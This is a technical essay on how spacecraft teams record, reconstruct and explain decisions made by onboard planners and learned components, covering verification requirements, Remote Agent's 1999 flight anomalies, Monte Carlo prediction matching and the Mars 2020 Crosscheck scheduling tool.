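> When the onboard planner rejects a requested observation, the ground system shall send the scientist who requested it an explanation within two hours of receiving the decision record. The explanation shall list the constraints or higher-priority activities that ruled the observation out and the values the planner used. To verify this requirement, the test team reruns the planner on 299 randomly chosen rejections from simulated days. In every case, the explanation must arrive on time, and the planner must reject the observation again, accept it once the team removes all the listed obstacles, and still reject it if the team removes all but one, whichever one remains.

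This test would catch the software that blamed the battery, because removing the energy limit would not bring the picture back while the camera was still cold. The last condition stops a tool from passing by listing every constraint in the plan, since most of them would make no difference. The test can't reveal an error in the planner's model of the spacecraft, because the rerun uses the same model. If the camera's warm-up time is an hour in the model but really 20 minutes, the explanation will be faithful but the rejection will still be mistaken. An engineer could notice this kind of error if the explanation lists the values the planner used.

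For an entry into safe mode:

> After any entry into safe mode, the spacecraft shall send the data that the fault-protection engineer needs to determine what triggered the entry and whether recovery can begin. The data shall include the monitor that triggered the entry, the readings that tripped it, and each action taken, with its time and result. The data shall arrive within the first ten minutes of contact, at the lowest data rate available in safe mode. The display shall separate measurements from any diagnosis. To verify this requirement, the test team injects 60 known faults into a test copy of the spacecraft, including 15 in which one failure sets off another. In all 60 cases, the data must arrive in time, identify the right trigger and list the actions in the right order. The display must never present a diagnosis as certain when the data fit more than one fault.

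ECSS already requires telemetry to include the reason for safe mode and people on the ground to control the recovery, so someone there will always need that reason. The rewritten requirement adds a deadline, a reader and a test. The deadline is measured from the start of contact, so the same limit works at the Moon and at Neptune. It also limits how much evidence the spacecraft can send, since ten minutes of contact at 10 bits per second carry only 750 bytes.

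The requirement leaves out the root cause because a supplier who had to name one in ten minutes would have an incentive to guess. Injected faults are useful here because the test team knows the right answer, which it seldom does in flight.

As an example of a learned component, suppose the orbiter carries a neural network that uses a small preview image to score how likely it is that cloud hides the target. The planner cancels the full image if the score is above a threshold.

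> When the planner cancels an observation because of the cloud score, the ground system shall give the autonomy engineer what she needs to tell whether the image, the network or the threshold was at fault. Within 24 hours of downlink, it shall supply the preview image, the score, the threshold, the network version, and the result of a check on whether the image resembles the training data. If the ground software also gives a reason for the score, the display shall label the reason as post-hoc. To verify the requirement, the test team replays 299 cancellations on a ground copy of the flight version. Every score must match the original to within 0.001 and fall on the same side of the threshold. If a post-hoc reason points to part of an image, covering that part must reverse the decision in at least 90 percent of cases, and covering an equal area elsewhere must reverse it in no more than 10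 percent.

Engineers can check most of the requirement exactly. As ECSS notes, most models give the same output for the same input once training has fixed their weights, so a replay is a fair test. The team has to replay the version that flew, because engineers often shrink a network to fit the onboard computer, and this can change its output. The ECSS handbook recommends also keeping the original version to help investigate suspicious results.

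The covering test is cruder, because an image with a blank patch may be unlike any of the network's training images. But it would at least expose a tool that highlights the same part of every image, regardless of which part the network used.

### Matching the demand to the risk

Applying these requirements to every decision would waste downlink capacity and engineers' time on trivial ones. How much explanation a mission should require depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how long people have to intervene.

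Existing ECSS terms can help describe how much damage a decision could do and whether it can be reversed. ECSS distinguishes temporary from permanent degradation. It calls a function mission-critical if running it incorrectly or at the wrong time could permanently degrade the mission, and locally critical if the damage would not spread to higher-level functions. The examples in the table are invented.

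| Decision | Cost if wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Time to intervene | What to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one of many similar pictures | A little data | Yes, by taking it later | Days | A weekly count of dropped pictures by cause, with details on request |
| Switch to the backup radio | A spare out of use | Usually | Hours | The trigger and the result at the next contact |
| Drop a picture during a one-time flyby | Unique data | No | None | Before uplink, simulations showing when the planner would drop it; afterwards, the full decision record |
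| Release a probe | Possibly the mission | No | About a day | An explanation before release, with time for the ground to cancel |
| Fire the engine to enter orbit | Possibly the mission | No | None | Extensive tests and hard limits before uplink; afterwards, the full decision record |

More serious consequences justify more evidence and a stricter pass mark. The explanation can usually come after a decision that people can undo, but it has to come before one they can't, provided there is time to act on the explanation.

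A team can calculate how much time is available to produce an explanation. Suppose software at Neptune decides to release a probe in 20 hours unless engineers on Earth cancel the release. Its report takes four hours to reach Earth, and a cancel command takes four hours to travel back. If the engineers need six hours to decide and to check the command, six hours remain for producing the explanation, including any wait for an antenna. If the software decided only eight hours ahead, signal travel would use all the available time, so the team would have to agree on the conditions for release before uplink.

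Even decisions with minor consequences should have some explanation requirement. A weekly count by cause takes little effort and could reveal a masked fault, such as the orbiter's failing battery.

### Whether tests and limits can replace explanation

For some decisions, a team might do better to spend the effort on testing and hard operating limits. The machine learning handbook describes a safety cage, in which rules, monitors and conventional software surround a learned model and intervene before its output can cause harm. In one example, a network uses images to estimate the distance between two spacecraft as one approaches the other in orbit. A Kalman filter, a conventional method of tracking motion from successive measurements, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, an alarm goes to the fault response, which can switch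 to other sensors or steer the spacecraft away.

The cage works whatever the reason for the bad estimate, so nobody has to understand the network in time to prevent a collision. The same applies to the handbook's Moon landing case, in which a network estimates the height at which the lander should fire its engine. A second height estimate from conventional software might prevent a crash, whereas an explanation could arrive too late. Engineers can also test a simple limit much more thoroughly than a neural network, which is why ECSS advises against using more machine learning to guard machine learning. However, a cage that is too tight will also block good outputs.

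This argument is strong about the moment of decision but weaker about what happens next, because engineers still have to diagnose failures that no one tested for. Teams design a cage by listing how each function could fail, so a failure missing from the list may have no rule to stop it. A limit can even help mask a fault, as the minimum charge did for the orbiter's battery.

An alarm also doesn't explain what went wrong. During an approach to another spacecraft, a dirty lens, unfamiliar lighting or a wrong starting position in the Kalman filter could each make the network's estimate look implausible, though in the last case the estimate was correct. Each problem needs a different correction before the next attempt.

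The handbook's recommendations partly support this reply. ECSS suggests that when a cage rejects an output, the software can log the inputs and outputs of both the model and the cage and, if it keeps a running record, the moments just before the rejection. The handbook also recommends monitoring a tested system throughout its life, because an ageing camera or a failed engine can take it outside the conditions in which it was tested.

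A mission can therefore reasonably drop the requirement to explain individual decisions when a tested limit contains the harm. How often it should do so depends on how well the team has foreseen possible failures, and these are easier to foresee for an image compression routine than for a planner on its first flight. Dropping the requirement to record inputs is much harder to justify, because engineers facing an unexpected failure can't recover data the spacecraft never kept.

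## Recording onboard decisions and reconstructing them on the ground

If an onboard planner drops a picture on Monday, the scientist who requested it may not ask why until Thursday. By then the battery has charged and discharged many times, the camera has warmed up and cooled down, and the planner may have revised its schedule hundreds of times. Unless the spacecraft saved the values the planner used on Monday, engineers can only estimate them.

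Ordinary telemetry may not contain those values. A telemetry channel might give the battery's charge every ten minutes, but the planner could have run between two samples or used a forecast instead of a measurement. The channel also doesn't show which alternatives the planner rejected. To explain the decision, the ground team needs a decision record, which is downlinked data showing the decision, its inputs, and the constraints or rules that determined it.

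### What a decision record contains

The entries in this table are invented. They describe a planner that dropped a picture because the camera couldn't warm up in time.

| Part of the record | Example | What an engineer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software and parameter versions | Planner 4.2, parameter file 31 (camera warm-up: 40 minutes) | Did the planner run with the code and settings the team expected? |
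| Intent in force | Goal set 112: picture 7, priority 3, between 10:00 and 10:30 | Had the team's latest changes arrived? |
| Believed state | At 10:05, camera at −20 °C, battery at 71 percent | Did the planner work from correct values? |
| What settled the choice | Warm-up would end at 10:45, after the window closes | Which constraint would have to change? |
| Action | Dropped picture 7, started a magnetometer reading at 10:10 | What did the spacecraft do instead? |
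| Result | Reading finished at 10:40 | Did the action work? |

The record should include the versions of the software and settings because teams change both. If the team shortens the warm-up time in the parameter file to 20 minutes on Wednesday, an engineer who looks up the current value on Thursday would wrongly conclude that the planner should have taken the picture it skipped before the change.

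A one-line reason for a decision is useful but incomplete. In an example from JPL, a spacecraft at Neptune skips further plume observations and takes more magnetometer data because it has reached its storage limit for images. An engineer would still want to know what the limit was and what memory usage the plan was based on. The spacecraft can save the constraint or higher-priority activity that ruled out the request without recording every alternative, which could run to thousands of combinations. The ground team can work out more from the inputs later.

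The software has to add the result after the action ends, and "success" can mean that the task ran as commanded or that it achieved its goal. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft: Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies* (Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano, 2024) presents a design for a record of executed tasks for MEXEC, a JPL planning and execution program that has flown on a small satellite called ASTERIA. The record gives the time at which each task entered each of six stages, from waiting for its conditions to completion, and stores separate results for the task and the goal behind it. If a vibrating spacecraft takes three blurry pictures, the task succeeds because the camera carried out every command, but the goal fails. An engineer who saw only the task result would have no reason to look for the vibration.

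### When the planner has the wrong information

The planner's believed state is the set of values it uses to represent the spacecraft and its surroundings, which may differ from the true state. Suppose the camera in the table was really at 15 °C and ready to use, but its thermometer had failed. Then the planner made a sound choice based on a wrong temperature. Engineers need to stop the planner from using that thermometer. Rewriting the planner would not fix the problem and could introduce new errors.

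The repair would be different if the camera really was at −20 °C but needed only 15 minutes to warm up, because the temperature would be right and the planner's model of the camera would be wrong. If the temperature and the model were both right and the picture would have fitted, the planning software probably has a bug.

To tell these cases apart, engineers need evidence that the planner didn't use. Plotting the failed thermometer's readings would only show the same error, but a second thermometer or the current drawn by the camera's heater might expose it. MEXEC gets some values from sensors and updates others itself, without a sensor, as tasks run, so the record should show which kind each value is.

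### Remote Agent in May 1999

Within a week, Remote Agent, the software that flew on the Deep Space One probe, had both a fault in its own code and a wrong belief. It consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out the plan, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) is the team's own account.

The experiment began on Monday 17 May. The day before, the team had run an identical copy of the planner on the ground under what they thought were the same conditions. During the experiment, they watched a simple graph of how far the onboard search for a plan had got after each step, which showed the planner undoing earlier choices much more often than the ground copy had. The plan turned out to be correct. The team later traced the difference to a file listing asteroids for navigation pictures. Its contents differed between the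 spacecraft and the ground, so the two planners had solved slightly different problems.

Around 7 on Tuesday morning, the team realised Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Regular "still alive" messages showed the program was running. It also sent a message for each significant event, which let the team rule out both a deliberate abort of the plan and a failure to send just one command. The executive had evidently stopped carrying out the plan in a way nobody had anticipated. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so the team used low-level commands to collect more information and then stopped the experiment.

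By late afternoon they had found the cause, a race condition between two threads (parts of the executive that run at the same time). The program lacked a critical section, a stretch of code that only one thread may run at a time, so the outcome depended on which thread got there first. If the wrong one did, each thread waited for an event from the other, and neither could continue. This had not happened in thousands of such races on the ground.

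The diagnosis took roughly a working day. The team quickly learned where to look from the event messages, but someone still had to find the error in the executive's code. Even a perfect record of the planner's decisions would not have revealed it, because the planner had worked correctly. The team could also request data from the spacecraft while the program was stuck. On a probe that is out of contact for days, the software would have to save that data itself.

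The team wrote a correction that day, but the project chose not to send it because the team hadn't tested it enough. Instead, they spent about ten hours overnight preparing and testing a six-hour experiment to cover their remaining objectives.

During that run, on Friday, a message about the ion engine disappeared between the flight software and Remote Agent, so the believed state of the engine differed from its true state. Because the telemetry included the messages passing between the two programs, the team immediately narrowed the problem down to a message that was either not sent or not received. They never found out why it went missing. The error happened to be harmless, and according to Bernard and colleagues, repeating the engine's status at regular intervals would have avoided it.

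### How much to send

Remote Agent ran for only a few days, but a spacecraft that replans for years has to limit what it sends about its decisions. Castano and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible to send the planner's full state every time it runs, or the images an event detector has examined.

In an invented example, a spacecraft runs its planner 200 times a day and may use 5 Mbit of each day's downlink for data about these decisions. A full snapshot of the planner's inputs and working memory takes 200 kB. Sending one for every run would take 200 × 200 kB × 8 bits per byte, or 320 Mbit a day, which is 64 times the allowance. Sending a compact 2 kB record instead would take 3.2 Mbit a day. Each record can hold a hundred state values at four bytes each, with about 1,600 bytes left for the versions, the constraints, the action and the result.

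The compact records leave 1.8 Mbit unused, enough for one full snapshot a day at 1.6 Mbit. The spacecraft could choose the snapshot by a rule, such as taking it from the first run that drops a high-priority activity, or engineers could request a particular one. To allow requests, the spacecraft must keep old snapshots until someone notices a problem and the request arrives. Thirty days of snapshots would fill 1.2 GB of onboard memory, which may be available even when the downlink lacks the capacity to send them all.

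Sending records only after a surprise would save still more, but designers would have to know in advance what will be surprising. The planner in the failing-battery case dropped only low-priority observations at first, so a rule triggered by dropped high-priority ones would have missed this. When no record arrives, operators also can't tell whether nothing unusual happened, the rule failed, or a packet got lost. A daily count of all decisions by type would reduce both problems and add only a few bytes.

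Another way to save space is to send only what has changed since the last record. Remote Agent's telemetry worked largely like this, so engineers could not always interpret a message without the earlier ones. The tool that displayed the plan's progress could not handle missing packets, so it showed some wrong information about what the spacecraft was executing. A simpler tool that listed the messages line by line marked each gap in their numbering, so engineers could at least see that something was missing. A mission that sends only changes should number its records and regularly send a complete state.

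Remote Agent also saved space by leaving out values that software on the ground could calculate. The spacecraft sent only the independent variables in Livingstone's model, and a copy of Livingstone on Earth calculated the rest. The spacecraft also kept log files containing the plans and a detailed trace of their execution, which it sent at the end of the experiment or on request.

### Replaying a decision on the ground

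Engineers can also run the flight planner again on Earth with the saved inputs. A successful replay shows the intermediate steps that were too large to send. Engineers can then change one input, such as the camera's temperature, and see whether the planner would have scheduled the picture. The test suggested earlier for explanations of rejected observations requires rerunning the planner with a changed input in this way.

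Replay requires deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same inputs. Besides the goals and the state of the spacecraft, these inputs include data from other onboard software. Remote Agent's planner, for example, queried the navigation software for asteroids to photograph and the attitude control software for the duration of each turn. A replay has to use the responses that the planner received in flight, along with the same software version, parameters, clock readings and any random numbers.

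Time limits can cause a replay to fail. Remote Agent's planner needed 50 to 90 minutes to make a plan, using about a quarter of the onboard processor, and it stopped if it ran out of time. A faster computer on the ground might find a plan that the spacecraft could not have found in time, and engineers would then be explaining a decision the spacecraft never made. Developers can avoid this by limiting the number of search steps instead of the running time. Race conditions are harder to handle. Tuesday's fault depended on the order in which threads ran, so saving the planner's inputs would not have been enough to reproduce it.

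Engineers should compare each replay with the recorded action before they rely on it. A replay that produces a different action cannot explain the decision, and one that produces the same action may have reached it for a different reason. For example, a planner may drop the same picture because the camera is cold or because the battery is low. Comparing intermediate steps is a stricter check. The planner on Deep Space One produced a correct plan, and engineers could tell only from the path of its search that its inputs differed from those on the ground. Even a perfect replay cannot detect a wrong belief about the spacecraft's state, because if a thermometer failed, the replay uses the same wrong temperature.

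### Matching the day to thousands of predicts

JPL researchers have designed tools for the common situation in which the ground has only some of the data. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) identifies three questions that operators must answer after a downlink: what the autonomy decided, why, and what state the spacecraft and its surroundings are in.

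Scientists and engineers begin work on the answers before uplink by describing what could vary, such as how long a task takes, how many plumes appear, or how likely the camera is to fail. The prediction software then uses the Monte Carlo method. It repeatedly draws a random value for each of these, simulates the spacecraft and its planner with those values, and stores the outcome. Castano and colleagues designed the software for a handful to hundreds of thousands of runs, spread over many computers.

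Large numbers of simulations are necessary because rare outcomes are easy to miss. An event that happens on one day in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 1,000 simulated days. JPL has also worked on software that learns which conditions to simulate next, so that it wastes fewer runs on ordinary days.

Nobody can read thousands of predicts, so another tool clusters them by which goals the spacecraft achieved and what went wrong. When the real data arrive, operators pick the cluster that resembles what happened and set the rest aside. For example, if the spacecraft detected a plume and made follow-up observations, operators can ignore simulations without a plume.

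Comparing a flyby only with similar simulations can reveal a problem that the full set would hide. Suppose the battery ends a flyby at 48 percent. Across 10,000 simulated flybys, the final charge ranges from 40 to 90 percent, so 48 looks normal. But in the 2,000 simulations where a plume interrupts the mapping, as one did on the real flyby, the charge never falls below 55 percent. This gives the power engineer a reason to check the battery, when the planner might otherwise have kept working around the problem. The tool also lists event records that arrived but weren't in any predict in the cluster, and predicted records that never arrived.

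JPL's Plan Reconstruction tool lets the autonomy engineer play back the planner's successive schedules and see which activities the spacecraft carried out. It also compares the states the onboard planner predicted with the states engineers later reconstructed. Castano and colleagues (2023) suggest that this comparison could expose errors in the planner's models. For example, if the planner predicts that taking a picture will use 60 watt-hours and the battery repeatedly loses 75, either the model or the hardware needs attention.

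The match is hard to judge by eye when there are many tasks, so in 2024 Bhamidipati and colleagues tried to measure it. Their method, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses one timeline to fit another, so a day that starts ten minutes late can still match its predict. The software gives each predict one score for how well the tasks match and another for how well the spacecraft's states match, with 1 as the best. It selects the predicts that score well on both and reports the highest average of the two scores.

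The researchers simulated an hour with ten tasks and made 150 predicts from it by adding noise and shifting the values. They then scored two more simulated runs. The one meant to resemble the predicts averaged 0.78 for tasks and 0.85 for states, while the one meant to differ averaged about 0.001 and 0.13. So the method can separate two very different cases, but real anomalies may be subtler, and the researchers used no flight data. They also assumed that the predicts covered the conditions the spacecraft might encounter, so a healthy response to something nobody had simulated could look like an anomaly. Matching is better at identifying what happened than why, since two runs with the same tasks and battery charge may have dropped a picture for different reasons.

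### Estimating what the spacecraft did not send

When a value is missing, engineers can estimate it from related data. For quantities such as battery charge, the 2024 study uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each value from the tasks' expected effects and corrects the prediction whenever a measurement arrives. The filter also calculates how uncertain the estimate is.

For problems with many connected unknowns, JPL's researchers use a factor graph. This is a diagram of a probability model, with one set of nodes for the unknown quantities and another for the factors. Each factor is a function that connects a few of the unknowns and has a high value when they fit together. For example, one factor might connect the direction the spacecraft is facing with the chance that its camera sees a certain region of Triton. The probability of a complete set of values is proportional to the product of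 all the factors:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁(X₁) × f₂(X₂) × … × fₘ(Xₘ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the unknowns, and each X is the small group of unknowns that one factor connects. A solver searches for the values that maximize the product.

Castano and colleagues give the example of a magnetometer with one strange reading. The unknowns are the true strength of the magnetic field at successive times. Some factors describe how quickly the field normally changes, and others connect each measurement to the true value at that time. If one measurement jumps more than noise could explain, the solver also tries a version of the graph without that measurement. If that version fits much better, the sensor probably gave a false reading.

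The same approach can help engineers interpret the report of no plumes on Triton, which could mean that there were none or that the detector threshold or sensor gain was wrong. JPL's graph has one set of unknowns for when a plume exists and another for when none does, and connects both to the detector's threshold. It also covers the case where the spacecraft didn't apply the threshold the team commanded.

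A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a series of reports can give stronger evidence of a fault than a single report. Suppose plumes are visible on 30 percent of passes. A working detector finds 90 percent of them, a detector with either fault finds 10 percent, and there are no false alarms. The team starts with a 90 percent chance that the detector works and a 5 percent chance of each fault. After one report of no plume, the chance that it works is still 87 percent. The probability of ten such reports in a row is (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)¹⁰, or about 4 percent, if the detector works, and about 74 percent if it has either fault. After ten such reports, the chance that it works falls to 34 percent, and the chance of each fault rises to 33 percent.

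Engineers can't tell the two faults apart from the reports alone, because both make the detector miss plumes equally often. A compact record could help. If it includes the threshold in use, engineers can check whether the spacecraft applied the one they sent, and if it includes the average brightness of each image, they may notice a wrong gain. The chance that the detector works also depends heavily on how common plumes are, which scientists may not know. If plumes are visible on only 5 percent of passes, there is still an 86 percent chance that the detector works after ten reports of no plume.

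Factor graphs can represent almost any relationship, but solving them takes a lot of computing. Vaquero and colleagues therefore use simpler hidden Markov models for questions with a few distinct answers, such as whether a plume is present. A hidden Markov model lists the possible states and the probability of moving from one to another. Using both methods can leave a team with several models of the same equipment. If someone updates the battery's capacity in only one of them, the tools could report a disagreement that has nothing to do with the spacecraft. Converting one kind of model into another automatically proved difficult, so the researchers made one engineer responsible for approving every change and making sure the other models match.

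The planner needs a model too, and Castano and colleagues admit that some planners are hard to represent. Their diagrams connect goals with the actions that serve them, which suits a planner that explicitly works towards goals. Other planners rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as trying the longest activity first, and the link between a goal and a decision is then too loose for a causal model. For these planners, they suggest replacing the diagram with the flight code itself, which is more accurate but much harder to interpret. An engineer could run that code on a hundred plausible versions of the missing state. If the planner dropped the picture in 98 of them, the missing values probably made little difference, but if it dropped the picture in 50, she would need the saved snapshot.

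## Explaining why a planner scheduled or rejected an activity

Once engineers have the planner's inputs, they can ask why it scheduled one activity, why it rejected another, and what change would have allowed the rejected one. Suppose a rover photographed a rock at 10:00 but never drilled into it. The planner may have scheduled the photograph because it came early in the queue, and rejected the drilling because the arm was busy. The drilling might have fit into the schedule if the arm's other job had ended 15 minutes sooner.

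Rejections are usually the hardest decisions to explain. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) point out that when a scheduler puts an activity at an unsuitable time, people can usually work out from the timeline which constraint is missing. A rejected activity does not appear on the timeline, and a combination of constraints may have caused the rejection.

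The planners in this section search an explicit model, unlike learned planners, so engineers can answer all three questions by searching the same model again.

### How Perseverance's scheduler places activities

Perseverance's mission has two schedulers that share one core algorithm, an onboard planner and a ground-based scheduler called Copilot. Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues (2021) report in *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that by March 2021 Copilot was scheduling the rover's sleep and heating every day. Both schedulers process activities one at a time in a fixed order. Once they place an activity, they never move or delete it during that run.

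The scheduler handles each activity in two phases. In the first, it calculates valid intervals for each constraint, which are the times when that constraint would hold for the whole activity. One constraint might be the window the scientists allow, and another the hours when the arm is free. The scheduler keeps only the times that satisfy every constraint. In the second phase, it searches those times for a start that leaves enough charge in the battery and stays below the peak power limit. It must also fit in any heating the activity needs, and any wake-up and shutdown. If either phase finds no suitable time, the scheduler rejects the activity and goes on to the next.

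The scheduler saves computation by not revisiting activities it has already placed. Agrawal and colleagues conservatively estimate that one run takes 60 seconds on board, where the scheduler has a share of a processor and runs several thousand times slower than on a typical laptop. Copilot could search more thoroughly, but the team gave it the same method to prepare people for the onboard version.

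The drawback is that the scheduler can reject an activity that would have fitted. Suppose a soil scan and a drill test each need the arm for an hour. The scan can run at any time between 10:00 and 13:00, preferably starting at 10:00, while the drill test has to run between 10:00 and 11:30. If the scan is first in the queue, the scheduler gives it the arm until 11:00. That leaves only half an hour for the drill test, so the scheduler rejects it. Both would have fitted if the scan had started at 11:00. An operator who is told that there was no way to fit the drill test in would therefore be misinformed, since the scheduler rejected it because the scan had the arm.

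The order of the queue therefore explains much of why the planner scheduled or rejected an activity, and it may differ from the scientists' own ranking. In the 2020 design, software sets the order by rules of thumb and then adjusts it with a "squeaky wheel" approach, which typically moves activities it failed to schedule up the queue and tries again. The scan may have gone first because of this process, without anyone deciding that it should.

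Energy limits can also cause an unnecessary rejection. In *Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover*, Chi, Chien and Agrawal (2020) compared three ways to check whether the battery can support an activity and chose one called Probe. It tests each stretch of time only at the moment closest to the activity's preferred start. Probe never accepts a time that would break the energy limit, but it can miss a valid time an hour later. A rejection for lack of energy may therefore mean only that energy was short at the moments the scheduler tested.

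### Finding the activity that got in the way

JPL built the Crosscheck tool to explain Copilot's schedules. It shows the schedule after each step, with the activities that have been scheduled, are still waiting or have failed to be scheduled, above graphs of energy and peak power. Clicking on an activity shows its valid intervals. For a scheduled activity, a science planner can see which times were open when its turn came and work out why it runs when it does.

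For an activity that failed, Crosscheck finds the earliest step at which it would have failed. It does this by moving the activity forward in the queue and running the scheduler again. Suppose a picture is 32nd in the queue, behind 31 other activities, and fails. Crosscheck could test it behind no other activities, then behind one, then behind two, and so on, but a binary search is faster because it halves the number of possibilities each time:

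| Activities ahead of the picture | Does the picture fit? | Possible first failures still left |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Yes | 16 to 31 |
| 23 | No | 16 to 23 |
| 19 | No | 16 to 19 |
| 17 | Yes | 18 or 19 |
| 18 | No | 18 |

After five runs, Crosscheck identifies the 18th activity as the one in direct conflict with the picture. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways science planners can then make room. They can change the constraints on the 18th activity, change an activity the scheduler placed before it so that the 18th ends up elsewhere, or change the constraints on the picture. Changing the 19th activity or any later one would not help until they have dealt with the 18th. A later activity may then also be in the way, so they need to run the scheduler and check again.

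Sometimes no other activity in the queue caused the rejection. If an activity requires the drill to be stowed and nothing in the plan stows it, the planner would reject the activity even if no others were queued. The science planners then have to add an activity that stows the drill.

An energy shortage rarely has a single cause, because all the rover's earlier activities drew on the same battery. Crosscheck therefore ranks the activities up to a chosen time by energy used. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, heating the drive system had used about 232 watt-hours by 08:50 and heating the arm about 162, while nothing else on the list had used more than 20. Heating takes longer in the cold, so moving the drive to a warmer hour might free more energy than dropping several small activities.

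The list can also mislead because it goes back to the start of the plan, even if the battery has fully charged since then. Activities before that recharge didn't contribute to the later shortage, and Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove them from the list. Peak power is simpler because only the activities running at that moment count.

### When an extra activity makes room

Binary search works only if adding activities never makes it easier to schedule the picture. If the scheduler can't fit the picture in after placing 15 other activities, it must also fail after placing those 15 and one more. This property, called monotonicity, is a reasonable assumption for most constraints, because the scheduler never moves the activities it has placed and each new one takes up more room.

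Crosscheck already handles one exception, where one activity makes others possible. For example, some activities can run only after another has stowed the drill, so testing them without the stowing activity would produce false failures. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the partial queue contains every earlier activity that could satisfy it.

Shared wake periods might be another exception. The following is an analysis of the published algorithms with invented numbers, not a reported fault. The rover has to be awake for most activities, which uses energy. Chi and colleagues explain that an activity that fits inside an existing wake period doesn't need its own.

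Suppose a picture may start at any time from 13:00 to 17:00, with 13:00 preferred. It uses 10 watt-hours, plus 30 for a wake period. At 13:00 the battery is only 30 watt-hours above its minimum, so the picture can't be taken then. While the rover sleeps, the battery gains 20 watt-hours an hour, so by 15:30 it is 80 above the minimum, which is enough. The scheduler doesn't check 15:30, because Probe tests an unbroken stretch of sleep only at the moment closest to 13:00.

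If a weather measurement is added to the queue ahead of the picture, the scheduler places the measurement at 15:30, where it uses 10 watt-hours plus 30 for the wake period and leaves 40 to spare. The measurement splits the afternoon, so the scheduler also tests the picture inside the new wake period. The picture needs only 10 watt-hours there, and it fits.

The picture and the measurement together use 50 watt-hours, more than the 40 the picture would have used alone at 15:30, so there was always room for the picture at that time. The scheduler places it only after the measurement joins the queue, because the measurement changes which times the scheduler tests. Sharing the wake period isn't enough to cause this. If the scheduler used a method that finds every valid time, this example would not break the binary search.

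Reich and Chien (2025) note in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* that activities using the same part of the rover can share its warm-up. Some heaters may be allowed to run only at certain times of day, so an activity that warms the arm during those times might also make a later arm activity possible.

The exception matters because the earliest failure may no longer be the one to fix. Suppose the picture first fails behind the 6th activity, fits again once the 18th provides a wake period, and fails for good behind the 25th. A binary search would test the picture behind 15 activities, where it fails, and then skip all the later positions. Crosscheck would then report the 6th activity, although the 18th has already solved that problem and the 25th is the one keeping the picture out. Science planners might rearrange the morning and still not get the picture scheduled.

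Testing every position would show the whole pattern. For 31 activities, this requires 32 runs instead of five, but a run that takes a minute on the rover should take a small fraction of a second on a laptop. How often such cases occur in real plans is unknown.

### The smallest set of incompatible constraints

Knowing which activity got in the way isn't always enough to decide what to change. If the picture failed in the first phase, Crosscheck also looks for a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, though removing any one of them lets the rest be satisfied.

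Crosscheck first checks each constraint alone. If one has no valid interval, it is the cause. Otherwise Crosscheck checks every pair of constraints, then every set of three, and so on, until it reaches a size at which some combination leaves no valid interval.

In an invented example, an activity needs the arm for 30 minutes. The scientists want it to run between 10:00 and 12:30. It can't start until another activity ends at 11:30, and the arm is free from 09:00 to 11:45 and from 13:00 to 18:00.

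| Constraints applied | Time left | Is there room for 30 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Window and earlier activity | 11:30–12:30 | Yes |
| Window and arm | 10:00–11:45 | Yes |
| Earlier activity and arm | 11:30–11:45 and 13:00–18:00 | Yes, from 13:00 |
| All three | 11:30–11:45 | No, only 15 minutes |

Any two of the constraints leave enough time for the activity, but all three together leave only 15 minutes. The team could keep the arm free until 12:00, so that the activity runs from 11:30 to 12:00. Or the scientists could extend their window to 13:30, so that it runs from 13:00 to 13:30.

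Either change is enough by itself. The earlier requirement for rejected observations calls for a different kind of list, in which every obstacle must be removed before the observation fits. A display should make clear which kind of list it shows, or an operator might make three changes when one would be enough.

Sometimes planners can change only one of the constraints that conflict. Yelamanchili and colleagues describe an activity whose allowed window falls during a communication pass that it can't run alongside. Science planners can't move the pass or alter the rule against overlap, so they have to change the window. In another case, two activities have to run at the same time but need the same equipment. The planners would probably change or remove the requirement that they run together.

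Comparing every combination of constraints could take a long time, because n constraints form 2ⁿ possible sets. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the worst-case work grows in proportion to n × 2ⁿ. However, Crosscheck groups the constraints into seven types, which gives only 127 combinations, and the largest conflict the team had found in a realistic plan had three members. A faster algorithm, QUICKXPLAIN, has existed since 2001, but comparing the combinations wasn't slowing Crosscheck down.

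Crosscheck's search stops at the smallest size of conflicting set it finds, so it can miss a larger one. If one pair of constraints conflicts and a separate set of three does too, Crosscheck reports only the pair, and the other conflict appears only after someone has repaired the first.

For failures in the second phase, Crosscheck reports why the scheduler rejected each start time it tried. It doesn't look for minimal conflicts among these failures. An activity might fail at 11:00 because the heater can't run then and at 14:00 because too many other things are drawing power.

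### What users made of Crosscheck

While developing Crosscheck, the team held weekly sessions in which science planners built plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to diagnose failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that the feedback was positive, and that people could usually tell what to change just by reading the notes attached to a failed activity. The valid intervals gave them more context. But people without a background in scheduling didn't know terms such as "valid interval", and they had to understand the queue before they could follow the whole display. The team expected new users to need in-depth training.

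This evidence is encouraging but limited. Agrawal and colleagues don't give the number of users or failures, or how often a repair worked on the first attempt, and they didn't compare Crosscheck with another tool. They also built Crosscheck themselves, and the sessions took place before the rover landed.

People kept using Crosscheck. Gaines and colleagues (2022) mention that it also helped the team understand constraints on activities that people had scheduled by hand. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) still includes it among the ground tools, more than a year after the onboard planner took over. Teams tend to drop tools that waste their time, so this suggests that Crosscheck is useful, but it doesn't show how often people draw the right conclusion from it.

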